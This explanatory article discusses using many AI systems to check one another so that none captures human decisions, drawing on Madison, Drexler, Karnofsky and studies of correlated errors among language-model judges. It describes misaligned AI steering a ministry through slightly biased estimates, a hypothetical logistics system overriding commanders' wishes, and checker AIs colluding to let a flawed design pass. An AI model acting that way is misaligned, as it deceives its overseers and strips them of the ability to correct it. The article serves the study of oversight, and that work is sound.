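# Using Many AI Systems to Check Each Other, So That None Captures Human Decision-Making

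## What capture of human decisions means, and why many AI systems might prevent it

Mutual checking among AI systems is an approach to AI safety in which many models, agents and institutions limit one another, so that people need not rely on any single one. (An agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal, such as running code or sending messages.) A better-known approach, alignment, tries to make an individual system pursue the aims of the people it serves; a system that pursues other aims is misaligned. Advocates of mutual checking model it on constitutions, audits and scientific criticism, where people who do not trust each other still get reliable results because each has a reason to expose the others' faults. Critics reply that AI systems may share the same faults, collude, or make arguments that the people judging between them cannot follow.

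The approach aims to prevent capture, a state in which human decisions reliably serve the aims of an AI system, or of whoever directs it, and the people affected can no longer correct this. Suppose a housing ministry gets all its advice from one model. The model summarises letters from the public, estimates what each policy would cost, drafts the options that reach the minister and, a year later, evaluates the option the minister chose. The civil servants who used to do this work have retired or moved on. The minister still signs everything, but if the cost estimates favour one kind of scheme, nobody in the ministry has a second estimate to compare them with, and the evaluation that might reveal the bias comes from the same model.

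*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilizational catastrophe, distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment by whether people can reverse it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. Their disempowerment becomes permanent only when they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Capture involves the same two losses, so heavy delegation alone does not amount to capture, but it can be limited to one ministry or one town.

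Capture is also narrower than loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It stresses that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as would happen if a faulty system wrecked the ministry's records. It adds that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A minister who lets software choose the order of building inspections has given up control at a low level but may keep it at the higher level, where the ministry decides what inspections are for. Capture is a loss of control at that higher level, after which the aims of some other person or system guide decisions.

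### Three routes to capture

A misaligned system can steer people. In the ministry, it would do this by shading estimates in one direction, too slightly for anyone to notice in a single paper. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists "Decision sabotage within major governments" as one of eight pathways to harm in a risk report on its own systems. Steering takes less skill if readers have stopped looking for mistakes. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical study of when people should defer to AI advice, describes how readers could stop looking because an opaque system with a superior record begins to seem infallible, even on questions where it lacks relevant information. Its users can then be worse off than if they had deferred to a human expert, whose errors are easier to detect.

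An owner can steer people through a system that works exactly as the owner intends. A vendor with a stake in prefabricated housing, or an official who writes the model's standing instructions, could bias the ministry's advice while the model obeyed perfectly. Aligning the model to its owner doesn't protect the public from this and may make it easier. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that well-behaved AI would not be enough for safety, because the people who deploy it might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious.

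People can also hand over decisions step by step until they cannot take them back, even if nobody intends that result. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to whole economies and states without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems, because institutions serve people partly because they need their labour. Decisions would then come to serve whatever targets the systems optimise. This route is the most disputed of the three. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in that account and a similar one, and says such scenarios commonly assume that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines.

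The routes to capture can combine. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from public information, describes a hypothetical defence ministry that buys an autonomous logistics system from a vendor and, under geopolitical pressure, deploys it with little adversarial testing. The system reroutes supplies according to its own threat assessments and begins to make purchases that depart from what commanders want, but its explanations satisfy its immediate overseers. Over six months the supply chain adapts to the system's choices until overriding them would disrupt operations, and the ministry discovers this weakness only after fighting has begun. The scenario is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a ministry can lose the power to correct a system well before anyone wants to use that power.

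### An ecology of AI systems and its levels

An ecology of AI systems is a set of separately built or separately controlled models, agents and institutions that interact and limit one another. A check is any system or person in the ecology that can detect, block or reverse what another system does. Checks exist, or could exist, at three levels.

The smallest setting is a single product. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a toy case in which a company uses one AI agent, Red, to decide which lake each of its factories dumps a pollutant into. Because agents are unreliable, the company adds two more, Amber and Green, and splits the decisions among the three. The paper defines a decision mechanism as ensuring *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for each harmful outcome. Two-oversight defends against one rogue agent, and (*k*+1)-oversight defends against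 *k* rogue agents acting together, since they cannot cause the harm unless at least one more agent fails. The company can sometimes get this property just by redistributing the same decisions among more agents, but not every decision process can be divided this way.

The next level consists of rival products and agents. The housing ministry could buy advice from two vendors and give each the other's drafts to criticise. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for such variety in scientific research because science as an institution has survived the errors of individual scientists. Its proposals include agents that vote to filter out fabrications and agents that look for flaws in each other's work and help to repair them. The paper argues that variety alone is not enough, because the agents must also work together well, and a single hierarchy under one cautious "manager" agent could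 suppress an unusual hypothesis before anyone developed it. The argument concerns discovery more than safety, but such a manager could also suppress a warning.

The widest level is institutional. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for rebalancing power among governments, companies, the public and AI systems, recommends competition among open-source, public and private AI development, and independent oversight bodies with subpoena power. It also recommends that states and citizens own some AI capability, so that they do not depend entirely on systems that companies control. Its other proposals are mandatory human override in high-stakes domains and sunset clauses, under which an AI system's authority to decide expires unless somebody renews it.

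A check at one level may not work against problems at another. Components inside one product can catch a faulty part, but the same owner controls them all, so a ministry that worries about its vendor needs a second vendor or an auditor with legal powers. Gradual handover is harder to stop by adding systems, because another AI adviser does not bring back the civil servants who could once have managed without one. Overrides and sunset clauses address the problem more directly, but they work only if people remain who can use them.

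### Madison and Minsky

The idea is much older than computing. In *The Federalist 51*, an essay defending the proposed constitution of the United States, Madison (1788) asked how a government could keep its branches apart in practice when written limits had failed to do so. (James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed authorship, and the internal evidence favours Madison.) He proposed giving each branch a will of its own, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He argued that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another or setting their pay, and that each branch should have the constitutional means and personal motives to resist encroachment.

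Two less famous passages from Madison bear on AI. He called dependence on the people the primary control on government and treated rivalry among the branches as an auxiliary precaution. He also compared two ways to protect a minority from an unjust majority. A society can set up a power independent of itself, such as a hereditary ruler, or it can contain so many separate interests that an unjust majority is unlikely to form. Madison thought an independent power was unreliable protection because it might side with the majority or turn on everyone. A single superintelligent guardian would be such a power, even if its makers meant well. The analogy has limits, because Madison knew roughly what ambitious officials want, while the goals of AI systems are harder to know. AI systems can also be copied many times, which officials cannot.

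The application to AI goes back at least to a conversation around 1990. In a note to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish the idea that people could get trustworthy answers about AI safety from individually untrustworthy AI systems. They would do this by engineering checks and balances among many diverse systems that robustly fail to cooperate with one another. Drexler did not publish the idea promptly, and the account rests on his memory alone. His later work developed the idea into a design in which different systems propose, carry out and oversee plans while humans choose among them.

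### The argument in premises

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, explains the difficulty in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* with an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars, with no trusted adult to help, and must hire somebody to run it. Some applicants are honest, some merely want to please, and some plan to steal the fortune. The child cannot tell them apart by interviewing them, but might do better by having the applicants criticise each other. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

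1. Nobody can verify a single powerful AI system well enough to trust it alone.
2. Systems that differ in their aims and in their errors can expose each other's faults.
3. Exposure leads to correction, as long as people keep the power to act on it.

If all three hold, people can keep their decisions correctable with the help of systems none of which deserves trust by itself.

Premise 1 draws on the gap between behaving well and appearing to behave well. Karnofsky adds that a system's conduct while humans are in charge is weak evidence of what it would do if they were not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, argues similarly in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive, so inspecting its behaviour cannot establish whether its good behaviour is genuine. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report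 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident.

Critics of premise 1 expect to be able to verify a single system adequately, either by reading its internal workings or by assembling evidence about its abilities, conduct and safeguards. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a serious attempt at the second approach in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models to be very low but not completely negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, endorsed that risk level but doubted some of the argument. The argument relied partly on the limited ability of Claude Opus 4, then the main model under study, to carry out complex sabotage undetected, and that support weakens as models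 improve. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, it at first concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR was judging the case presented, so its conclusion does not show that the risk was high, but it does leave premise 1 credible for now. If verification improves enough to refute the premise, checks would still be useful against an owner who misuses a well-understood system.

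The argument depends more on premise 2, to which critics raise two objections. One is that different systems may make correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. According to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), nominally independent agents may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence, and rapid exchange among them can amplify an early mistake. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) extends this concern to the public: if most people rely on agents with overlapping data and similar objectives, they may all come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. The strength of this objection depends on how much the systems have in common. A ministry whose two advisers run on the same underlying model gets less than a fully independent second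 opinion, but it can ask for reviewers from different model families and record their judgements before they see each other's.

The other objection is that systems meant to check each other might collude against the people relying on them. Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out. In his example, one AI designs a technology and another, with different aims, checks the design for humans. The designer commits itself to share the spoils with any checker that lets the design through. Both systems then gain from staying silent, so their different aims don't lead either to expose the other. The bargain requires a checker that can verify the designer's commitment, which Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences could not do. Drexler denies that collusion is inevitable, even among superintelligent systems, because developers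 can choose how diverse the systems are and which of them can communicate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how capable the systems are and how much of their situation people still control.

Karnofsky himself raises an objection to premise 3, the problem of the referee. If one adult tells the eight-year-old that another is lying, and the accused denies it, the child may have no way to find out who is right. Other critics doubt that people will keep the power to act. The defence ministry in *Signals in the Noise* learns what is wrong too late to unwind its dependence. According to Chin and colleagues, anyone in control needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. AI systems that expose each other mainly improve the sensing. Intervention also fails if there is a dominant system, meaning one AI system, or one group acting as a unit, that all the others together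 cannot stop. Researchers call the extreme case a singleton.

### Why many authors want alignment as well

Drexler argues that solving the technical problem of aligning superintelligent entities is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It is unnecessary because people can organise high-level AI capabilities without building a single superintelligent entity, and insufficient because people may deploy AI badly. In the same essay, he still calls further progress in alignment "extraordinarily important", partly because better-aligned AI is more useful and safety will depend on useful AI.

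Karnofsky lists "AI checks and balances" as one of three hopes. The others are "digital neuroscience", which would let people read a system's aims directly, and "limited AI", which would withhold certain knowledge or confine a system to short-term goals. He is not confident in any of them, and has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He fears that checks will work well at first, then break down as people build more capable systems. He later co-wrote the pilot sabotage report with three others, so he has also worked on assurance for individual models.

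The hopes also help each other. An auditor AI that can read another system's internals can show a human referee evidence instead of only making an accusation. Limited systems can serve as extra watchers, since a more powerful system would have to deceive a variety of them as well as the humans, and they are less dangerous if they go wrong themselves. The lake example gives another reason to want both. A mechanism with three-oversight withstands two rogue agents but is not guaranteed to withstand three, so its protection depends on how many agents are rogue to begin with, which alignment aims to reduce.

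## Why several checks can fail together

The simplest way to avoid relying on one AI system is redundancy, which means running several checks on the same work so that a fault gets through only if all of them miss it. This works well when the checks miss different faults, but if they miss the same ones, extra checks add little protection and their agreement can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

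### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose the housing ministry has three AI systems review every cost estimate, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. Suppose also that the misses are independent, so the second system is no more likely to miss a faulty estimate that the first missed than any other, and likewise for the third. The second system then misses 10% of the faulty estimates that the first missed, leaving 1% of all faulty estimates undetected, and the third misses 10% of those, leaving 0.1%. In general, if *n* independent checks each miss a fault with probability *p*, all of them miss it with probability *pⁿ*.

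Now suppose a tenth of each system's misses have a cause that all three share, such as an out-of-date price index in their training data. That cause makes all three miss the same 1% of faults. Each system still misses 10% of faults overall, so it misses about 9.1% of the remaining 99%, independently of the other two. All three together therefore miss 1% + (99% × 0.091³), or about 1.1% of faults. That is about eleven times the 0.1% they would miss together if all their misses were independent, even though nine-tenths of each system's misses still are.

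*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the general formula. If a shared cause makes every check fail with probability π, and each check otherwise fails independently with probability *a*, then *n* checks all fail with probability π + (1 − π)*aⁿ*. Adding checks shrinks *aⁿ* but does not change π, so the probability that all the checks fail never falls below π.

| Number of checks | Faults that all miss, if independent | Faults that all miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
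|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

### Majority votes and the jury theorem

These figures assume that any single check can stop an estimate. This rule increases false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly objects to 10% of sound estimates, independently of the others, together they stop 27% of sound estimates. Many systems use a majority vote instead.

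The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and all vote independently, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the panel grows. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with nine it is right 90% of the time. On questions that each voter is more likely to get wrong than right, the majority's chance of being wrong rises towards 100% instead.

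Correlated votes break the theorem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the damage with a formula from survey statistics. Averaging *n* independent votes divides their variance, or random scatter, by *n*. If the votes have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, averaging divides the variance only by

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is therefore the effective number of independent voters. Here *r* is 0 for voters who err independently and 1 for voters who always err together. Ten voters with *r* = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A thousand such voters would still count as fewer than 2, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*.

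The effective number is a useful warning, but it can't replace a count of joint failures. Chen proves that for three or more checks, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. Suppose each of three checks misses half of all faults, and each pair misses a quarter together, as they would if their failures were independent. All three might miss a quarter of faults, if the third check misses every fault that the other two both miss, or there might be no fault that all three miss.

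### Programs written by separate teams

Forty years ago, software engineers tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. In the 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification, and a computer runs them all on each input and uses the majority output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways ran a traffic system around Gothenburg that turned signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently, but nobody had yet tested that rigorously.

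*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports such a test. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

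Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, and eight programs failed together on two cases. Programs from different universities failed on the same cases, so shared teaching did not explain the joint failures. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Several others forgot that three points forming an angle of 180 degrees lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most relevant professional experience also made several of the common mistakes.

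Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the result. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the hypothesis of statistical independence, and that critics had misdescribed their work. They had said in the original paper that N-version systems might still be worth building, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Later research by Hatton found useful gains in reliability even without independence.

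In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from five vendors, which wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification in three programming languages. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, gives the results for the 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 6 for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust. The actual numbers were 426, 424 and 424. The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs had, but their failures coincided at least as strongly, and changing the programming language made no clear difference.

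### Language models that make the same mistakes

Most current AI agents run on large language models, which learn from overlapping collections of text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 of these models. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a lenient baseline, since some wrong options seem plausible to everybody. But shared wrong answers still matter for mutual checking because they look like confirmation, whereas different wrong answers produce a disagreement that somebody can investigate.

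Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. In the larger set, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to the rate of agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those similarities. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. A ministry that buys from two vendors may therefore be getting two nearly identical models.

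In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how much more often two models agree than their accuracies alone would produce, as a fraction of the largest possible excess. The result is 0 for models that agree no more than independent models would, and 1 for complete agreement. Among 130 models sorted into five bands of ability, those in the higher bands were more similar to each other, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. If the trend continues, the models best able to find hard faults will also be the most likely to share blind spots.

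Those studies used models that are now old, but Chen found shared failures in a 2026 pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail together on 2.1%. The count is small, and because the grading was automatic, a faulty reference answer would also look like a failure by all 67. Chen also tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, grading the answers by running the code, and all 18 failed on five of the problems.

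Asking one model the same question many times is the easiest form of redundancy and one of the weakest. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a university course drew 50 answers per question from a family of OpenAI models. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than a smaller model in the family but no more accurate.

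### What shared mistakes do to AI judges

Developers increasingly check language models by having other models judge their work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test.

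Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks another model's mistake as correct when it would make the same mistake itself, so the bias does not require loyalty between systems. For the same reason, the judge marks down more accurate models on the questions where they are right and it is wrong.

A panel of AI judges protects against shared errors less than its size suggests. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed,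 they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was wrong 37% of the time when any judge dissented.

Many of those sentences are ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings that most people didn't share. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine models still counted as only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

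Using judges of different designs doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models, which reason before answering, with decision models, which return only probabilities over a fixed list of answers. Each judge assessed the same 5,003 combinations of a piece of work and a marking criterion, all of which humans had also marked. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%, but that overlap is less surprising because the Decider is itself an adapted language model.

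Sending the decision model's doubtful cases to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the overlap may reflect a shared standard rather than shared mistakes, since most of the judges marked more harshly than people did. That would still be a problem for a ministry, because unanimity among AI reviewers would hide the fact that people would have decided differently.

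Researchers have also looked for independence inside the models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading both their answers and their activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. To read the activations they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns which patterns accompany true claims. If two checks accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same false claim with probability

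*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The probes lowered this rate from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely by being more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25). Looking inside a model can therefore make a check more accurate without making it more independent. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, an advantage the written answers did not have.

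All these experiments measure unintentional mistakes on questions that nobody chose in order to defeat the checks, but capture may involve deliberate faults. A vendor who wants to get a biased estimate past three AI reviewers will look for a bias that all three overlook, so a joint failure rate of 1% on random faults offers little reassurance. Gradient Institute warns in *Scaling Sameness* (2026) that a single malicious input could defeat every agent built on similar models at once. Systems that exchange messages can also persuade each other of an error, and systems with aims of their own might cooperate to hide one, but systems that share a blind spot can fail together without any contact.

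### Ways to buy independence

Adding a model from a second developer is the easiest way to make checks more independent, but the evidence on how much it helps is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though together they did better than any one of them. Kohli found a smaller gap between the two correlations, and the three most closely correlated pairs in that study each combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8%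 to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose slightly. None of these studies tests whether a second developer protects against the first biasing its own model on purpose, which may be the best reason to use one.

Diversity can also reduce accuracy. By the formula above, two checks that each miss 10% of faults, with a correlation of 0.36, both miss the same 4.2% of faults. Suppose the ministry replaces one of them with a less similar system that misses 20% of faults. Even if the correlation falls to 0.26, the share that both miss rises to 5.1%. Voting has the same weakness. When Chen tested every trio from a pool of 15 models on a hard test, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the trio, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. But among models of similar quality, mixed trios were about 2.7 points more accurate than repeated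 answers from the best model.

Training models on different data and with different methods would address the cause more directly, but few buyers can commission a new model. Even developers have no established method, since Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without making it less capable is an open problem. Changing the instructions is easy but barely helps. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answer options still left Kohli's nine judges worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.9.

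Checks that use no AI fail for different reasons. A simple program can recompute a total, compare a price with last year's contracts or refuse a payment above a limit, and persuasive writing cannot change its result. Such rules cost little to run but are narrow. They cannot judge, for instance, whether a forecast of housing demand is reasonable. They can also repeat a mistake in the specification, which research on N-version programming identified as an important source of shared faults. If the same official writes the rules and the AI reviewers' instructions, one misunderstanding can make both checks fail.

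Human reviewers cost far more per case, but they may add more independence. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the nine models. The comparison favors people because the human majority defined the right answer, so a misconception that most people share would count as correct. People working separately can also make the same mistakes, as the 1986 programmers did. Reviewers lose much of their independence if they see the AI's verdict first and defer to it. A ministry also has to keep employing people who could do the work unaided.

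### Measuring joint failure before relying on it

Vendor names and system designs are poor guides to independence, so people who rely on several checks need to measure how often the checks fail together. They can do this directly by giving every check the same cases with known answers and counting the cases that all of them miss. Chen uses this count to show buyers when combining models cannot pay for itself. For example, if all the models fail together on at least 5% of questions, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more than 95% of the time.

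For safety, the highest joint failure rate consistent with the test matters more. With no joint failures in 130 cases, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. If the three checks failed independently, they would be expected to fail together in 0.1% of cases. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that, a ministry would need about 3,000 graded cases with no joint failures.

The test cases must also resemble the real work. Chen gave a pool of models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, and for each question at least one model answered correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, they all failed on the same 10 questions. Most of the ministry's questions do not come with options, so a multiple-choice test would make its checks look safer than they are.

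Correct answers are often unavailable, but Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to detect shared errors without them. They ask two models about opposite claims in separate questions, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both claims has made an error, whichever claim is true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. As long as exactly one claim in each pair is true, the proportion of pairs on which this happens is a guaranteed minimum for the rate of shared error.

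The method misses every case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, but the method could certify only 2% to 11% without labels. The researchers also trained a detector to pick out these false claims. It worked fairly well on familiar material, ranking a false claim above a true one 82% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but on new datasets this fell to about 64%.

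Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on novel or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign once the checks are in use. A ministry could send a random sample of such cases to people who have not seen the AI verdicts. It could also repeat the original test whenever a vendor updates a model.

When failures are very rare, no practical test is large enough to show that checks fail independently. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, found in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability such software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Where one joint failure could be catastrophic, people therefore have to plan for shared faults they cannot measure, and keep some way to reverse a decision that every check approved.

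## Giving AI systems different goals

AI reviewers can also fail together because they all pursue the same wrong goal. Suppose the housing ministry tells three very different AI reviewers to keep building costs down. All three may approve a cheap estate on a flood plain without misjudging its cost. If the reviewers had different goals, at least one of them might object.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI systems, so people should make use of misalignment instead of trying to eliminate it. They propose a population of competing agents with partly overlapping goals, in which the agents whose goals are closest to human interests cooperate to stop any single agent from dominating.

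In an approach called agentic neurodivergence, each AI agent has its own objective function, the standard by which it rates possible actions. One agent might aim for the best overall outcome, another might follow rules strictly, and others might pursue truth or novelty. No central system manages them, because a manager would be one more agent that nobody could fully control.

### The argument from undecidability

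The claim of impossibility rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable. In their *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues connect the halting problem to the behaviour of AI agents:

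1. Take any program and any input, and build an agent that runs the program on that input in the background.
2. Design the agent so that its answers settle down if the program stops, and keep changing if it does not.
3. A general method for predicting whether an agent's answers settle down would then also solve the halting problem.
4. Nothing can solve the halting problem in general, so no such method exists.

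They also cite Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Rules for controlling an AI system would form another such system and have the same limitation, as would rules for controlling the controller. They conclude that nobody can force a general AI system to be aligned.

That conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that no single method works for every possible agent. It doesn't show that every agent is misaligned or that nobody can verify a particular one. For example, a program that prints "no" and then stops is easy to verify.

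Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that no verifier can correctly label every AI model as aligned or misaligned, because somebody could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. But engineers can avoid arbitrary models by starting with components they have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve safety.

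A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always stops. If its inputs are *L* bits long, engineers could in principle test all 2*ᴸ* of them, but even an input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values, which is far too many to test. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a judge function checks each output and replaces any that it rejects with a safe default. This makes the whole system aligned by construction if the judge function is right.

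The main difficulty is writing the judge function. A ministry could easily write one that blocks payments above a limit, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every biased forecast. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, also warns that being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned.

Restricting the system has another limit, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises against Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Engineers may be able to certify one fixed, finite system, but if the system can rewrite its own code, there is no general way to tell whether it will still be safe after the next change. Using a second AI system to check the first does not help, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI system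 would itself be general and would need its own supervisor.

This objection applies to mutual checking as much as to alignment, but only if the goal is an infallible guarantee. People can forbid a system to modify itself, or retest it after every update, and accept strong evidence instead of proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or certainty, but a housing ministry could accept some loss of each.

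Undecidability is also no reason to prefer many agents to one. A single program can simulate a population of agents, so the same theorem implies that no general method can predict whether a population will stay balanced. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues write that steering an AI system's behaviour is "equally impossible" for the same reason. They offer a probability argument and an experiment on the separate question of whether varied populations are safer in practice.

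According to the probability argument, the chance that all agents become harmful at once falls exponentially with their number if their objectives are unrelated. This is the *pⁿ* formula again, and it fails if the agents share errors from their training, which they may do even when their goals are unrelated.

The formula also measures the wrong risk. If each of ten agents independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that all ten are harmful is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one is harmful is about 65%. Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one is harmful, so safety depends on whether the others can stop it.

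### Ten debates among language models

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had language models debate ten ethical questions, such as whether to ban factory farming and whether people who are suffering should have a right to assisted death. They ran separate debates with models they classed as proprietary, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and with open models, which anyone can download and modify. The participants took turns until they had made 50 comments, begun to repeat themselves or used up 45 minutes. The debates produced 1,029 comments in total.

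Each group also included "red agents" to disrupt any emerging consensus. In the proprietary-model group, a human expert in AI ethics played this role, making provocative arguments against putting human interests first. In the open-model group, two other models played it. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against human-centred values, and TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions, such as government by AI to enforce ecological balance.

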